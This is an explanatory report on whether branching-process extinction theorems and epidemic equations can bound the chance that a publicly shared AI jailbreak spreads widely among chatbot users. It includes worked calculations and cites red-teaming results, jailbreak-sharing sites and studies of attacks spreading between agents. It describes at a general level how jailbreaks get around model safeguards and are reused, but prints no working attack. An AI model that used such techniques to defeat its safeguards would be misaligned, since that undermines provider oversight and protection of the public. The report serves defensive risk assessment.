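# Do branching-process extinction results bound the chance that a shared jailbreak spreads widely among AI users?

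## What would it mean to bound the spread of a shared jailbreak?

A jailbreak is an input, usually with unusual wording, that gets an AI model to do something its safeguards are meant to prevent. The companies that run chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini train them to decline certain requests, such as those for help with malware or biological weapons. Many companies also add classifiers, smaller AI systems that check a conversation and block it when it looks dangerous. Since at least early 2023, people have posted jailbreaks on public websites, where others can copy them. Branching process theory, which mathematicians use to study family trees and the first days of epidemics, includes exact results on how often a chain of copying stops by chance. The question is whether those results set an upper limit on the chance that a shared jailbreak spreads widely.

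### Jailbreaks that other people can reuse

A jailbreak is worth sharing when it works for requests its inventor never had in mind. Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025), who built *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME*, a dataset of jailbreak attempts from 2023, split a malicious prompt into an exploit (the wording that gets the model to comply) and a payload (the harmful request). In a general-purpose jailbreak, the exploit works with nearly any payload. On JailbreakChat, a website where users posted jailbreaks and voted on them, an entry could end in a placeholder. The next user only had to replace it with a request, and didn't need to know why the wording worked. A single-purpose jailbreak fits one payload, so hardly anyone else has a use for it. Piet and colleagues believe that most jailbreaks in circulation have been general-purpose, but their dataset can't confirm this because it excludes single-purpose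 ones by design.

Researchers call a jailbreak universal when it works across a wide range of harmful requests, but their definitions differ. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, requires success on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain such as cyber attacks. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk from December 2025, Davies means a recipe that gets a user through a harmful process requiring many exchanges with the model, rather than one that produces a single toxic reply. Under either definition, a universal jailbreak may work on only one company's model.

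Such jailbreaks exist. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 records that the institute's testers had found one for every system they had tried. In July 2026 FAR.AI estimated that $58 was enough to find one that worked on Grok 4.5 in every domain tested. Its testers found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and put the cost of finding one by their method above $14,000. Copying a jailbreak that somebody else has found and posted costs almost nothing, so for a model that is expensive to break, it matters a great deal whether a single jailbreak spreads.

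The broader term "misuse technique" covers any repeatable way of getting harmful output from an AI system, whether or not it defeats a safeguard. The UK AI Security Institute found that some systems answered some malicious requests without a jailbreak. Its testers also noted that anyone who downloads an open-weight model (one whose internal parameters the developer has released) can cheaply remove its trained refusals. The same mathematics describes the spread of jailbreaks and other misuse techniques, but the ways to stop them differ. A provider can patch a jailbreak of a model it hosts, by changing the model or its filters so that the jailbreak stops working, but it cannot patch copies on other people's computers.

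### The comparison with disease

The equivalent of an infected person in an epidemic is an adopter, someone who has started using the technique and not just read about it. An adopter's offspring are the people who adopt the technique directly from them. If Ana sends a jailbreak to three people who start using it, and one of them passes it to two more, Ana has three offspring, not five.

The reproduction number, R, is the average number of offspring per adopter while few people have the technique. *Stochastic epidemic models* (Britton, 2009) gives the original medical definition, which is the average number of new infections that one infectious person causes before recovering. R is defined for the early stage because once a jailbreak is common, many of the people an adopter might tell already know it, and the average falls.

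If R is above 1, each adopter passes the technique to more than one other person on average, but a chain of one or two people can still easily die out. Suppose each adopter passes the technique to either three others or nobody, with equal probability, so that R is 1.5. Half of all chains end with the first person, and some of the rest end a step or two later, when all the new adopters happen to keep the technique to themselves. In total, about 62 per cent of chains die out (own calculation). A chain that has already grown to several hundred adopters almost never does, because hundreds of separate lines would all have to end.

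A branching process describes this story mathematically as a random family tree in which each member independently has a random number of offspring. Britton explains that an epidemic in a large population resembles one early on because the first few infectious contacts almost never reach the same person twice, so the branches don't interfere with each other.

Later in the spread, there are so many cases that good and bad luck roughly cancel, and the infected share of the population follows a smooth curve. Ordinary differential equations (ODEs), which give the rate of change at each moment, describe that curve. The larger the population, the closer the fit, and this is called the ODE limit. For an R of 1.5 and a small infected fraction at the start, Britton's equations end with about 58 per cent of the community infected. Because the equations allow no chance of an early end, they describe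 how far a technique would go after take-off, meaning once it has survived the early random phase and is on its way to a sizeable share of the population, and the chance of take-off has to come from the branching process.

### Three things "widely" can mean

"Spreading widely" could mean that a large share of users adopt the jailbreak, that a large number do, or that it leads to a lot of harm. The theory fits the first meaning best, because take-off concerns the share of users who adopt the jailbreak.

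In a large population, a jailbreak can spread widely in one of the first two senses but not the other. Among 100 million users, 50,000 adopters are 0.05 per cent. An epidemiologist would hardly call that a major outbreak, but a provider's security team might well call it a disaster. Adoption can also reach that level without any take-off. Suppose 10,000 people pick up a technique from one popular post, and each adopter then passes it on to 0.8 new adopters on average. Every chain dies out, after about 50,000 adoptions in total (own calculation). A proof that the technique can't take off would be correct here, but it wouldn't rule out those 50,000 adoptions.

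Harm is even harder to infer from the number of adopters. In mid-2026 Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, published a draft scale for the severity of jailbreaks in cybersecurity. Assessors score how much the jailbreak adds to what an attacker can do with existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how much effort it takes to turn into a working attack, and how easily an attacker can obtain it. A technique that is already public gets the top score for ease of access. This factor is the closest to spread, but it doesn't give the probability that many people will adopt the technique. In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, proposed its own rating system, which also grades scope and ease of deployment, according to *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026).

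How widely a jailbreak spreads is only loosely linked to how much harm it does, as one of Anthropic's hypothetical examples shows. A jailbreak that let a model discover Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software, would have been severe in December 2021 if no other tool could find the flaw. The same jailbreak would rate zero for capability gain today, because every scanner detects Log4Shell. One adopter in 2021 could have done more damage than ten thousand now. From here on, "wide spread" means spread to a large share or a large number of users, and it includes harm only where the text says so.

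### An estimate and an upper bound

An estimate of a probability is a best guess and can be too high or too low. An upper bound is a figure that the probability can't exceed as long as the stated assumptions hold. If a jailbreak's true chance of take-off is 10 per cent, then 8 per cent is a good estimate but not a valid upper bound, because the true chance is higher. A figure of 60 per cent is a valid bound, even though it would be a bad estimate. A bound of 100 per cent is always valid, but it is useless because it rules nothing out.

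The extinction results are theorems that give an exact probability of extinction for given odds of having no offspring, one, two and so on, but somebody has to measure or assume those odds. If R is below 1, every chain ends, but if R is above 1, knowing R is not enough to give the chance of take-off. Suppose each adopter in the made-up case instead passed the technique to one person or to two, with equal probability. R would still be 1.5, but no chain could die out because every adopter would have at least one offspring. The chance of take-off would rise from about 38 per cent to 100 per cent (own calculation). An upper bound on that chance therefore requires an upper bound on how well the technique passes between people, which has to come from evidence about people.

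A provider would want either figure mostly because reacting fast can disrupt service for all users, even when a jailbreak has barely spread. On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the US Commerce Department used export controls to bar the company from supplying them to foreign nationals, as Fortune (2026) reported. The department acted after Amazon researchers reported getting around some of Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everybody. Fable 5 came back on 1 July with a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases but also flags harmless coding requests more often. As far as Anthropic's account goes, the technique had barely spread. The company described no use of it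 by attackers, and its tests showed that weaker models could find the same software flaws.

An estimate of the chance of spread would help with routine work, where a provider with many reports and few engineers could first handle the jailbreaks most likely to spread, and errors on individual reports would partly cancel out. A bound would help with rarer and harder choices, such as whether to leave a severe jailbreak open over a weekend while engineers build a fix that blocks fewer innocent users. A best guess of 2 per cent is not very reassuring if the true chance could be 30 per cent, but a sound upper bound of 2 per cent would be reassuring, at least about spread. For the most severe class, Anthropic plans to start deploying preliminary mitigations as soon as it has confirmed the severity, without first working out the odds of spread. That seems the right policy while nobody has a trustworthy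 bound.

### Does the comparison hold?

One reason for optimism is that most shared techniques disappear before many people use them, as we would expect from a theory in which chains often die out even when R is above 1. Criminal use of AI may follow a similar pattern. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime* (2026), a study of how cybercriminals take up AI tools, notes that many experiments fail before they scale. If a newly shared jailbreak usually dies out without intervention, a provider can treat most of them calmly.

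This agreement between theory and observation is weak evidence for the theory, because techniques also vanish when they never worked or when a provider patched them, regardless of luck in the first few copies. An average over everything people post is also a poor guide to the rare jailbreak that works well, which is the kind providers worry about. According to the same study of cybercriminals, early successes may get copied from one area of crime to others.

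A deeper doubt is whether the spread of a shared jailbreak has the family tree that branching-process theory requires. A person with influenza can infect only the people they meet, but a posted text reaches everyone who visits the page for as long as it stays up. JailbreakChat ranked its entries by net votes, so a visitor could pick up a popular jailbreak without any contact with an earlier adopter. FAR.AI's testers found that some working jailbreaks used building blocks that a person could find in public forums and code repositories in about fifteen minutes of searching. It is hard to say which earlier adopter is the parent of such a person, and without an answer the family tree is not well defined.

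But people do copy attacks from one another. *What Victims Take Away* (2026) examined Tensor Trust, a game in which players attack one another's AI defences and can see the attacks made against them. Players tended to reuse the attack texts that had succeeded against them, and 23.2 per cent of successful attacks in the sample used a text that the player had received before first using it. This looks much like infection, but the game gives each victim a copy of the attack, and ordinary chatbot use has no close equivalent.

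No research preprint seems to apply an extinction theorem to jailbreaks among human users, though a blog or forum post may have tried. The existing applications concern AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks and exchange messages or files with little supervision. *EVOMAL* (2026) states such a theorem for malicious code that spreads among coding agents. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers* (2026) models harmful messages between financial agents as a branching process, but only in the early phase. It also notes that on a forum where every agent reads every post, one post reaches all the other agents at once. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) provides the most measurements, giving values of R for several models and a figure for how unevenly the agents spread the infection. Even for agents, these inputs are hard to obtain. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), which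 adapts epidemic equations to agents that go off course, warns that R has to be estimated for each deployment and can't be read directly from a one-step benchmark.

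## What do the early-extinction results prove?

The simplest branching process is the Galton–Watson process. It starts with one adopter, who has a random number of offspring, X: none with probability p₀, one with probability p₁, two with probability p₂ and so on. Each of those offspring then has offspring with the same probabilities, independently of everyone else. These probabilities make up the offspring law, and R is its average. The process puts no limit on the number of people, but any chatbot has a finite number of users. Mathematicians have shown that the extinction results carry over to finite populations, where they are upper bounds.

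### Where the extinction probability comes from

The extinction probability, q, is the chance that the tree grown from one starting adopter eventually stops growing. *Sensitivity analysis of epidemic forecasting and spreading on networks* (2025) derives it by looking at the first person only. With probability p₀ that person has no offspring, and the chain is over. With probability p₁ they have one, whose own chain must then end, which happens with probability q. With probability p₂ they have two, and both chains must end, which happens with probability q². Adding up the cases gives

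q = p₀ + p₁q + p₂q² + p₃q³ + …

The generating function of the offspring law is f(s) = E[s^X], the average value of s raised to the power X. The right-hand side is this function at s = q, so the equation becomes q = f(q).

The number 1 always solves this equation, because the probabilities add up to 1, but there may also be a smaller solution. Britton and Pardoux (2018), in *Stochastic Epidemic Models with Inference*, determine which solution is q by following the chain one generation at a time. Let zₙ be the chance that the chain has ended by generation n. Then z₁ = p₀, and each later value is zₙ = f(zₙ₋₁), because the chain ends within n generations exactly when every offspring's chain ends within n − 1. These values increase with n, but they can't exceed the smallest solution, because f is an increasing function. They converge to that solution, so q is the smallest root of q = f(q) between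 0 and 1.

In the earlier example, each adopter passes the technique to three others or to nobody with equal probability, so f(s) = ½ + ½s³. The chance that the chain has ended is 50 per cent after one generation, then 56, 59 and 60 per cent after the next three, and it levels off at 61.8 per cent. The equation q = f(q) reduces to q³ − 2q + 1 = 0, whose roots between 0 and 1 are 0.618 and 1 (own calculation).

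Whether a root below 1 exists depends on R. The curve of f rises from p₀ at s = 0 to 1 at s = 1, bending upwards, and its slope at s = 1 is R. If R is 1 or less, the curve stays above the diagonal until s = 1, so the only root is 1 and extinction is certain. The one exception is when every adopter has exactly one offspring, in which case R is 1 and the chain never ends. If R is above 1, the curve is below the diagonal just before s = 1, so it must meet the diagonal at some smaller s, and q is less than 1.

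A chain that survives also grows. Britton and Pardoux show that the size of generation n, divided by Rⁿ, converges to a random number. Under a mild condition on the offspring distribution, that number is positive whenever the chain survives. In this model, a technique with an R of 1.5 therefore can't hover at fifty adopters indefinitely, because it must either die out or keep growing.

If m people start sharing a jailbreak independently, all m chains must end for it to die out. The probability of that is q to the power m, where q is the probability that a single chain ends. With q at 0.618, one chain has a 61.8 per cent chance of ending, but ten independent chains have only a 0.8 per cent chance of all ending (own calculation).

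### How uneven spreading changes the odds

Techniques with the same R can have very different values of q. Suppose R is 1.5 and every adopter shares for the same length of time, telling people at random moments. The number of offspring then follows a Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of chance events. If adopters share at the same rate but lose interest after exponentially distributed times, the number of offspring is geometric, and Britton shows that q is then 1/R.

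Real spreading is often more lopsided than either, with most people infecting nobody and a few infecting dozens. Epidemiologists usually describe this with the negative binomial law, which has a dispersion parameter, k. A small k means that a few adopters do most of the spreading. The generating function is f(s) = (1 + R(1 − s)/k)^(−k), and the variance is R + R²/k. Setting k to 1 gives the geometric law, and a very large k gives the Poisson. Solving q = f(q) for each law at R = 1.5 produces these figures (own calculation):

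| Offspring law | Variance | Adopters with no offspring | Extinction from one start (q) | Take-off from one start | Take-off from ten starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisson | 1.5 | 22% | 42% | 58% | over 99.9% |
| Geometric (k = 1) | 3.75 | 40% | 67% | 33% | 98% |
| Negative binomial, k = 0.1 | 24 | 76% | 93% | 7% | 50% |

A k of 0.1 is plausible for a real epidemic. *Estimating the overdispersion in COVID-19 transmission using outbreak sizes outside China* estimated k at about 0.1 early in the pandemic, with a plausible range of 0.05 to 0.2 if R was 2.5. It suggests that about a tenth of cases caused 80 per cent of transmission. Jailbreaks may not have the same k, but the example shows how much the answer can change across realistic values.

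Uneven spreading raises q because extra offspring bring diminishing returns. Without a first offspring, an adopter's chain ends. A thirtieth adds very little, since the chain would probably have survived with the other 29. If we take the only offspring from many adopters and give them all to a few, R stays the same but most chains end. *Superspreading and the effect of individual variation on disease emergence* (Lloyd-Smith et al., 2005) makes this point about real diseases. When infectiousness varies a lot between people, more outbreaks die out early, but those that survive grow faster.

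Leskelä and Ngo (2015), in *The impact of degree variability on connectivity properties of large networks*, call one law more variable than another if the two have the same average and every convex (upward-bending) function has an average at least as large under the first. For any s between 0 and 1, s^X is a convex function of X, so the more variable law's generating function is at least as high at every such s, and its smallest root can't be lower. A larger variance alone doesn't guarantee this, because two laws can have different variances without either being more variable in this sense.

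A provider will rarely know the whole offspring distribution. An R above 1 alone puts no ceiling on the chance of take-off, as the earlier example of adopters who each told one or two people showed. *Extinction in a branching process* (2012) works out the extreme cases for someone who knows only the average and the largest possible number of offspring. Knowing the largest number still gives no ceiling, because in the case most favourable to survival everybody has at least one offspring, so extinction is impossible. The same information does give a useful upper limit on the chance of extinction, but that is a lower limit on take-off, and a provider that wants to know how bad things could get needs an upper one.

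For a given R, the chance of take-off has an upper limit if we make the modest assumption that each adopter passes the technique on at random moments, even if some share more keenly than others. The number of people each adopter passes it to then varies at least as much as a Poisson distribution with the same R, so the Poisson figure is the upper limit. Whatever the value of k, the chance of take-off from one start is at most 58 per cent at an R of 1.5 and at most 18 per cent at an R of 1.1 (own calculation). The limit could fail only if people shared more evenly than they would at random.

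We can also put a ceiling on the chance of take-off without knowing R. The terms of the generating function are never negative, so f(s) is at least p₀ + p₁s, and q is therefore at least p₀/(1 − p₁). Leskelä and Ngo use the same step to bound the size of clusters in networks. With the negative binomial law in the table, 76 per cent of adopters tell nobody (p₀) and 7 per cent tell exactly one person (p₁). Those two figures alone put the chance of take-off from one start at no more than 18 per cent (own calculation). The true chance is 7 per cent, so the bound is loose, but it may be easier to obtain. A sample of adopters could easily miss the rare person who recruits hundreds, and that would affect the estimate of R much more than the estimated share who recruit nobody.

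### From family trees to finite populations

In a finite population, some of the people whom an adopter tells will already have the technique. Peter Whittle dealt with this problem in 1955, as Barbour (2007) recounts in *Coupling a branching process to an infinite dimensional epidemic process*. He bounded the early epidemic above and below by two simple branching processes with slightly different rates. Every contact succeeds in the faster process, while the slower one allows for a small share of contacts that reach people who have already caught the disease. The epidemic's chance of staying small lies between the two processes' extinction probabilities, which are nearly equal when that share is small.

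Ball (1983) found a more direct method, called a coupling, which builds the epidemic and the branching process from the same random events so we can compare them person by person. Ball and Donnelly (1995), in *Strong approximations for epidemic models*, extended it to a general class of epidemics in closed populations where any two people are equally likely to meet. The 1983 paper did not cite Whittle, but Ball later acknowledged, in *The threshold behaviour of epidemic models*, that Whittle's paper contained the first threshold theorem for random epidemics and that the faster of Whittle's two processes was the same as the branching process in the coupling.

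*On a stochastic model of epidemic spread* (Svensson, 2018) gives a version of the construction that needs no formulas. It starts with the full branching tree and, for each birth, picks one of the N people in the population at random. If that person has already been picked in the tree, the birth is a "ghost"; otherwise, it is a real adoption. A ghost adds an adopter with further offspring to the tree but changes nothing in the population, because the person already has the technique. Once every ghost and all its descendants are deleted, the remaining births have exactly the same probabilities as the epidemic.

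The construction only ever removes people. Whatever the size of the population, the epidemic is therefore never larger than the tree that it came from, and so

P(at least n people adopt) ≤ P(the tree reaches at least n).

This inequality makes the branching result an upper bound as well as an approximation. It holds even if the branching process describes the later stages badly. In those stages, the tree may be growing without limit while the real epidemic has no one left to reach.

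When R is above 1, a chain can reach n adopters either by surviving forever or by growing large before it dies out. The second is rare. With R at 1.5 and k at 0.1, chains that die out contain only 3.3 adopters on average, and at most 0.3 per cent of all chains reach 1,000 adopters and then die out. Another 6.8 per cent survive forever, so the chance that a single chain reaches 1,000 adopters is at most about 7.1 per cent, in a population of any size (own calculation).

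The theory is also a good approximation in quite small populations. Britton simulated 10,000 epidemics in a community of 1,000 people. Each epidemic had one initial case, an R of 1.5 and a geometrically distributed number of new infections per case. The outbreak stayed small in 67.8 per cent of the simulations, compared with the 66.7 per cent predicted by the branching process. A gap in this direction is expected, because an epidemic in a finite community can take off slightly less often than the branching process but not more often.

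The epidemic and the tree stay identical until two contacts reach the same person, so working out how long that takes is a version of the birthday problem. The number of pairs of contacts that could reach the same person grows roughly with the square of the number of contacts. Britton and Pardoux show that the chance of no ghost in the first j contacts is at least 1 − j(j + 1)/(2N). For a chatbot with 100 million users, that chance is at least 99.5 per cent for the first 1,000 contacts. By 10,000 contacts, which is the square root of 100 million, the chance that at least one ghost has appeared is about 39 per cent (own calculation). This is why textbooks say the epidemic and the tree agree only up to about √N infections.

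One ghost among 10,000 adopters makes little difference, so the approximation stays accurate after the exact match ends. Barbour and Utev showed in 2004, for one standard epidemic model, that the probabilities of the two processes stay close until the number of infections approaches N to the power ⅔. For 100 million users, that is about 215,000 (own calculation), or only about 0.2 per cent. Barbour later proved a similar result for a model of parasitic disease. Estimating spread beyond that point requires the equations for later growth, but the upper bound holds throughout, including beyond √N.

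### A simpler bound when R is below 1

When R is below 1, every chain ends, and the question becomes how large it gets first. The expected number of adopters is easy to find. If m people start, they have mR offspring on average, those have mR² between them, and so on. The total, including the m people at the start, is

m(1 + R + R² + R³ + …) = m/(1 − R).

The earlier figure of 50,000 adoptions from one popular post is this formula with m = 10,000 and R = 0.8.

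Markov's inequality turns the average into a bound on large outbreaks. If the average total is 5, then totals of 1,000 or more can't happen more than 5 times in 1,000, because those cases alone would push the average above 5. In general,

P(total ≥ n) ≤ m / (n(1 − R)).

With an R of 0.8, one starting case and n = 1,000, the bound is 0.5 per cent. Because of the coupling, the bound applies to the epidemic as well as to the branching process.

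This bound holds for any offspring distribution with a mean of 0.8, whatever the value of k, but it is usually far too cautious. In Britton and Pardoux's exact formula, the probability that the tree ends with exactly n members is 1/n times the probability that n independent adopters have n − 1 offspring between them. (The total is n − 1 because everyone except the first adopter is somebody's offspring.) For Poisson offspring with an R of 0.8, the chance of reaching 1,000 adopters is less than one in a trillion. For a k of 0.1, it is about one in 10,000, still fifty times lower than the bound (own calculation).

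Markov's inequality allows for large outbreaks even when R is below 1, and its caution looks less excessive when one person can recruit many others at once. Suppose that one adopter in 1,250 recruits 1,000 people and the rest recruit nobody. R is still 0.8, but the chance that a single start leads to more than 1,000 adoptions is now at least 0.08 per cent (own calculation). *Quantifying superspreading for COVID-19 using Poisson mixture distributions* makes the general point that large outbreaks can happen with an R below 1 when transmission varies a lot between people.

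The bound weakens quickly as R approaches 1. With one start and a target of 1,000 adopters, it is 2 per cent at an R of 0.95, 10 per cent at 0.99 and 100 per cent at 0.999, where it rules nothing out. When R is exactly 1, extinction is certain but the expected total is infinite, so the method gives no bound. More starts also weaken the bound. At an R of 0.8, going from one start to 200 raises it from 0.5 per cent to 100 per cent (own calculation).

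### What has to be true for the bound to hold

The bounds above are guaranteed only if adopters act independently, their average number of offspring never rises as adoption grows, and m includes every introduction, meaning every fresh start that doesn't come from an adopter already counted. Calculating the bounds also requires knowing R and, when R is above 1, enough about the offspring distribution.

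Models usually assume independence, which makes the assumption easy to overlook. In *Modelling the Stochastic Importation Dynamics and Establishment of Novel Pathogenic Strains*, for instance, Curran-Sebastian, Andersen and Bhatt (2024) assume that everyone mixes evenly and acts independently. The assumption fails if heavy spreaders tend to recruit other heavy spreaders. Suppose a tenth of users are hubs, who recruit 5 new users each on average, and everyone else recruits 0.3. The average over all users is 0.77, so if new adopters are a random sample of users, every chain dies out. But if 30 per cent of the people whom hubs recruit are also hubs, each hub produces 1.5 new hubs on average, and the technique can spread widely (own calculation).

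*Epidemic amplification by correlated superspreading* (2025) measures this effect in a model with an R below 1 and a k of 1. A slight correlation between a person's infectiousness and that of the people they infect raised the size of a one-in-a-hundred outbreak from about 100 cases to about 1,000. Above a critical correlation, the epidemic could sustain itself even with R still below 1.

People who are easy to reach may also spread a jailbreak the most, as a regular on several jailbreak forums might. *Dependence Structure and Epidemic Outcomes in Heterogeneous SIR Models* (2026) proves that, for fixed distributions of these two traits, a major outbreak is most likely when ranking people by either trait gives the same order. A modeller who knows both distributions but not the correlation can use that case to calculate an upper bound on the chance of a major outbreak.

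In networks, the rule that unevenness makes extinction more likely can reverse. If half of all people have one contact and half have two, the average is 1.5 and a large random network splits into short chains. If instead five sixths have one contact and one sixth have four, the average is still 1.5, but a single connected cluster contains about 35 per cent of everyone (own calculation). Leskelä and Ngo attribute such reversals to the fact that a person reached through a contact tends to have more contacts than average.

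When R is below 1, the sum m(1 + R + R² + …) is a valid upper limit as long as no adopter's expected number of offspring, given everything that has happened so far, is above R. This condition is weaker than full independence, so it allows two adopters to coordinate, or both to go quiet when a website closes. The hubs still break it, because someone a hub recruited has an expected number of offspring well above 0.77.

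The coupling is the reason average offspring must never rise. Deleting ghosts accounts for adopters who become less effective because others already have the technique, but not for adopters who become more effective, for instance because a jailbreak's popularity persuades people to try it. The real epidemic would then contain adoptions with no counterpart in the tree, and could outgrow the tree. A modeller could restore the bound by using the highest level of spreading the technique will ever reach, rather than the level seen at the start, but would have to predict that highest level.

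A provider that misses introductions will underestimate the chance of take-off, because the probability that a single chain dies out is raised to the power m, the number of introductions. With an R of 1.5 and a k of 0.1, a provider that sees one introduction and misses nine others will put the chance of take-off at 7 per cent when it is 50 per cent. Curran-Sebastian and colleagues point out that in epidemics, repeated arrivals from outside keep adding cases even while local chains are dying out.

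Even epidemiologists with international case counts struggle to estimate R and the offspring law precisely. When the analysis of COVID-19 outbreak sizes estimated R and k together, the plausible range for R ran from 1.4 to 12, and the data did little to constrain the upper end. Such an error matters most when R is near 1, where the available bound changes. Suppose a provider's best estimate of R for a new jailbreak is 0.8, but its evidence is consistent with values up to 1.1. The ceiling on the chance of reaching 1,000 adopters from one start then rises from 0.5 per cent to about 18 per cent, even assuming that people share at random moments (own calculation).

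## What do the equations for later growth add?

The extinction results cover the start of a chain, and ordinary differential equations describe its later growth. The equations give the share of users that a technique reaches once it has taken off, and roughly how long that takes, but they can't give the chance that it takes off.

### From random events to a smooth curve

The usual model sorts users into three groups. Susceptible users have not adopted the technique. Infected users have adopted it and still pass it on, while recovered users have adopted it but no longer pass it on, although they may keep using it. Their shares of the population are s, i and r, which add up to 1. Each infected user passes the technique to random people at a rate of λ a day and stops doing so at a rate of γ a day. The average adopter therefore shares for 1/γ days, and R is λ/γ. Passing the technique to someone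 who already has it changes nothing. The equations are

s′ = −λsi

i′ = λsi − γi

r′ = γi

where the dash means the rate of change per day. The term λsi is the rate of new adoptions, which is high when many people are sharing and many others don't yet have the technique. The share of users who have ever adopted it is i + r.

People actually adopt one at a time and at unpredictable moments. Kurtz (1970), in *Solutions of ordinary differential equations as limits of pure jump Markov processes*, proved that a random process of this kind follows such equations more closely as the population grows. The main condition is that the average number of events per day is the population size N times a smooth function of the population shares. Adoption meets this condition because there are Nλsi new adoptions a day on average. If N doubles and the shares stay the same, there are twice as many adoptions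 a day, but each one changes the shares half as much, so the curve keeps its shape and the random fluctuations around it shrink.

This is the ODE limit. Among N random events, the surplus or shortfall due to chance is typically about √N, so the shares typically differ from the curve by about 1/√N. For a chatbot with 100 million users, that is 0.01 per cent of users, or 10,000 people.

The equations assume that anyone can pass the technique to anyone else. *Stochastic epidemics in a heterogeneous community* (Tran, 2021) describes the different limiting equations that apply when a disease spreads only along a social network.

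### Why the equations can't give the chance of take-off

The second equation can be written as i′ = (λs − γ)i, so i stays at zero if it starts there. When R is above 1 and nearly everyone is still susceptible, the bracket is positive and i grows from any positive starting value, however small. With an R of 1.5 and a k of 0.1, about 93 per cent of real chains from one adopter would die out, but in the equations every one of them grows. Britton and Pardoux warn that the equations are "of no help" in finding the probability that a single case leads to a major epidemic.

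Kurtz's theorem still holds when a technique starts with one adopter, but it is too imprecise to describe the early spread. Among N = 100 million users, one adopter is a share 10,000 times smaller than the typical random error of 1/√N, so at the theorem's level of precision one adopter is the same as none. The theorem also covers only a time window whose length stays fixed as N grows. As Barbour, Hamza and colleagues (2013) point out in *Escape from the boundary in Markov population processes*, it then implies only that the share stays close to zero throughout the window. This is true because a technique with one first adopter needs a time proportional to the logarithm of N to reach a sizeable share, which for large enough N is longer than any fixed window. A longer window doesn't solve the problem, because the error bound in Britton and Pardoux's proof grows exponentially with the window's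 length.

### A random delay joins the two phases

Barbour and colleagues connected the two descriptions, following an idea that Whittle and Kendall had put forward in the 1950s. At first, the branching process applies. If the chain survives, the number of people sharing the technique after t days settles into the form

W·e^(αt)

where α = λ − γ is the growth rate and W is a random number that depends on luck in the first few steps. A first adopter who happens to tell four people on the first day will tend to produce a large W, and one who tells nobody for several days a small one. If the chain dies out, W is zero.

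Multiplying an exponential curve by a constant has the same effect as moving its starting date. If the number of sharers doubles every two days, a chain with a W of 2 is always two days ahead of a chain with a W of 1. In general, W shifts the curve by (ln W)/α days. Barbour and colleagues proved that, in a large population, this shift is the only important effect of early luck. If a technique takes off, its spread then follows the solution of the equations, earlier or later by a random amount that soon stops changing.

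The proof by Barbour and colleagues requires a stage at which both the branching process and the equations are accurate. With N = 100 million users, the branching process stays accurate up to about 215,000 adopters, and the equations can be used once there are well over √N, or 10,000. The proof switches from one to the other at N to the power 7/12, or about 46,000 adopters (own calculation).

Suppose a technique with an R of 1.5 spreads among a billion users, and the number of people sharing it doubles every two days. With a W of 1, going from one adopter to ten million takes 23.25 doublings, or about 46.5 days (own calculation).

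Morris, Maclean and Black (2023), in *Computation of random time-shift distributions for stochastic population models*, show how to calculate the distribution of possible delays. When adopters share for exponentially distributed times, as in the equations above, W for a surviving chain is exponentially distributed with mean 1/(1 − q), which is 3 in this example. Half of the surviving chains would reach ten million sharers within about 44 days, and nine in ten would do so between day 40 and day 52 (own calculation).

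The solution of the equations that starts from one adopter corresponds to a W of 1, which is the average over all chains, including those that die out with a W of zero. The surviving chains therefore average above 1, and 72 per cent of them reach a given size sooner than the equations predict (own calculation). A provider that used the equations to estimate how long it had to patch a technique would usually have less time than it expected.

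These calculations assume a large population, but any major chatbot has enough users. Morris and colleagues compared calculated delays with simulations of a similar model and found clear differences in a population of 1,000 but only minor ones at 10,000.

A tenfold increase in users adds less than seven days to the time a jailbreak takes to reach a given share of them. After that, the speed of the spread does not depend on N, provided N is large. In the example with a billion users and a W of 1, the jailbreak reaches 1 per cent of users in about 43 days and 52 per cent about 20 days later (own calculation).

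### How far a technique goes after take-off

The final size, z, is the share of users who have adopted the technique by the time the spread ends. We can find it by counting. Over the whole spread, zN adopters pass the technique on about RzN times, including to people who already have it. These attempts land on users at random, so each user receives Rz of them on average, and the chance of receiving none is e^(−Rz). Leaving aside the few people who started the spread, the users who receive none are exactly the ones who never adopt, and their share is 1 − z. Therefore

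z = 1 − e^(−Rz).

The differential equations lead to the same result. Dividing the first by the third gives ds/dr = −Rs, so s falls as e^(−Rr). At the end nobody is still sharing, so r = z and s = 1 − z.

Zero always solves the final-size equation and corresponds to a technique that never took off. When R is above 1, there is one other solution. It is 18 per cent at an R of 1.1, 58 per cent at 1.5 and 80 per cent at 2 (own calculation), so a modest error in R can change the final size a lot. The number of people sharing peaks when s has fallen to 1/R, well before the spread ends. With an R of 1.5, this happens once a third of users have adopted the technique. After the peak, each adopter reaches less than one new person on average, but so many people are still sharing that adoption continues to 58 per cent.

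Chance has little effect on this figure in a large population. Britton and Pardoux give a formula for how much major outbreaks vary in size. With an R of 1.5 and exponentially distributed sharing times, the standard deviation is about 58 people in a population of 1,000 and about 18,000 people, or 0.02 per cent of users, in a population of 100 million (own calculation).

The count used only the average of the offspring distribution. A major outbreak has so many adopters that the total number of attempts is close to R times their number, whether everyone shares about equally or a few people do most of the sharing. Miller (2019), in *Distribution of outbreak sizes for SIR disease in finite populations*, explains that this holds for any offspring distribution when the population mixes evenly and everyone is equally susceptible. At an R of 1.5, the chance of take-off from one start is 58 per cent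 with Poisson offspring and 7 per cent with a k of 0.1, but a technique that takes off reaches 58 per cent of users in both cases.

In the Poisson case, the chance of take-off and the final size are both 58 per cent. Barbour and Reinert (2013), in *Approximating the epidemic curve*, explain why by tracing the spread backwards. They start with a random user and find everyone who would pass the technique to that user, then everyone who would pass it to those people, and so on, which forms a second branching process. In a major outbreak, the user almost certainly adopts the technique if this backward tree survives, and probably doesn't if it dies out. Since attempts land on users at random, the number of people who would pass the technique to any one user follows a Poisson distribution with average R, however unevenly people share. The final size is therefore always the survival chance of a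 Poisson tree. The chance of take-off is the survival chance of the forward tree, which depends on how evenly people share, so it equals the final size when the forward tree is also Poisson.

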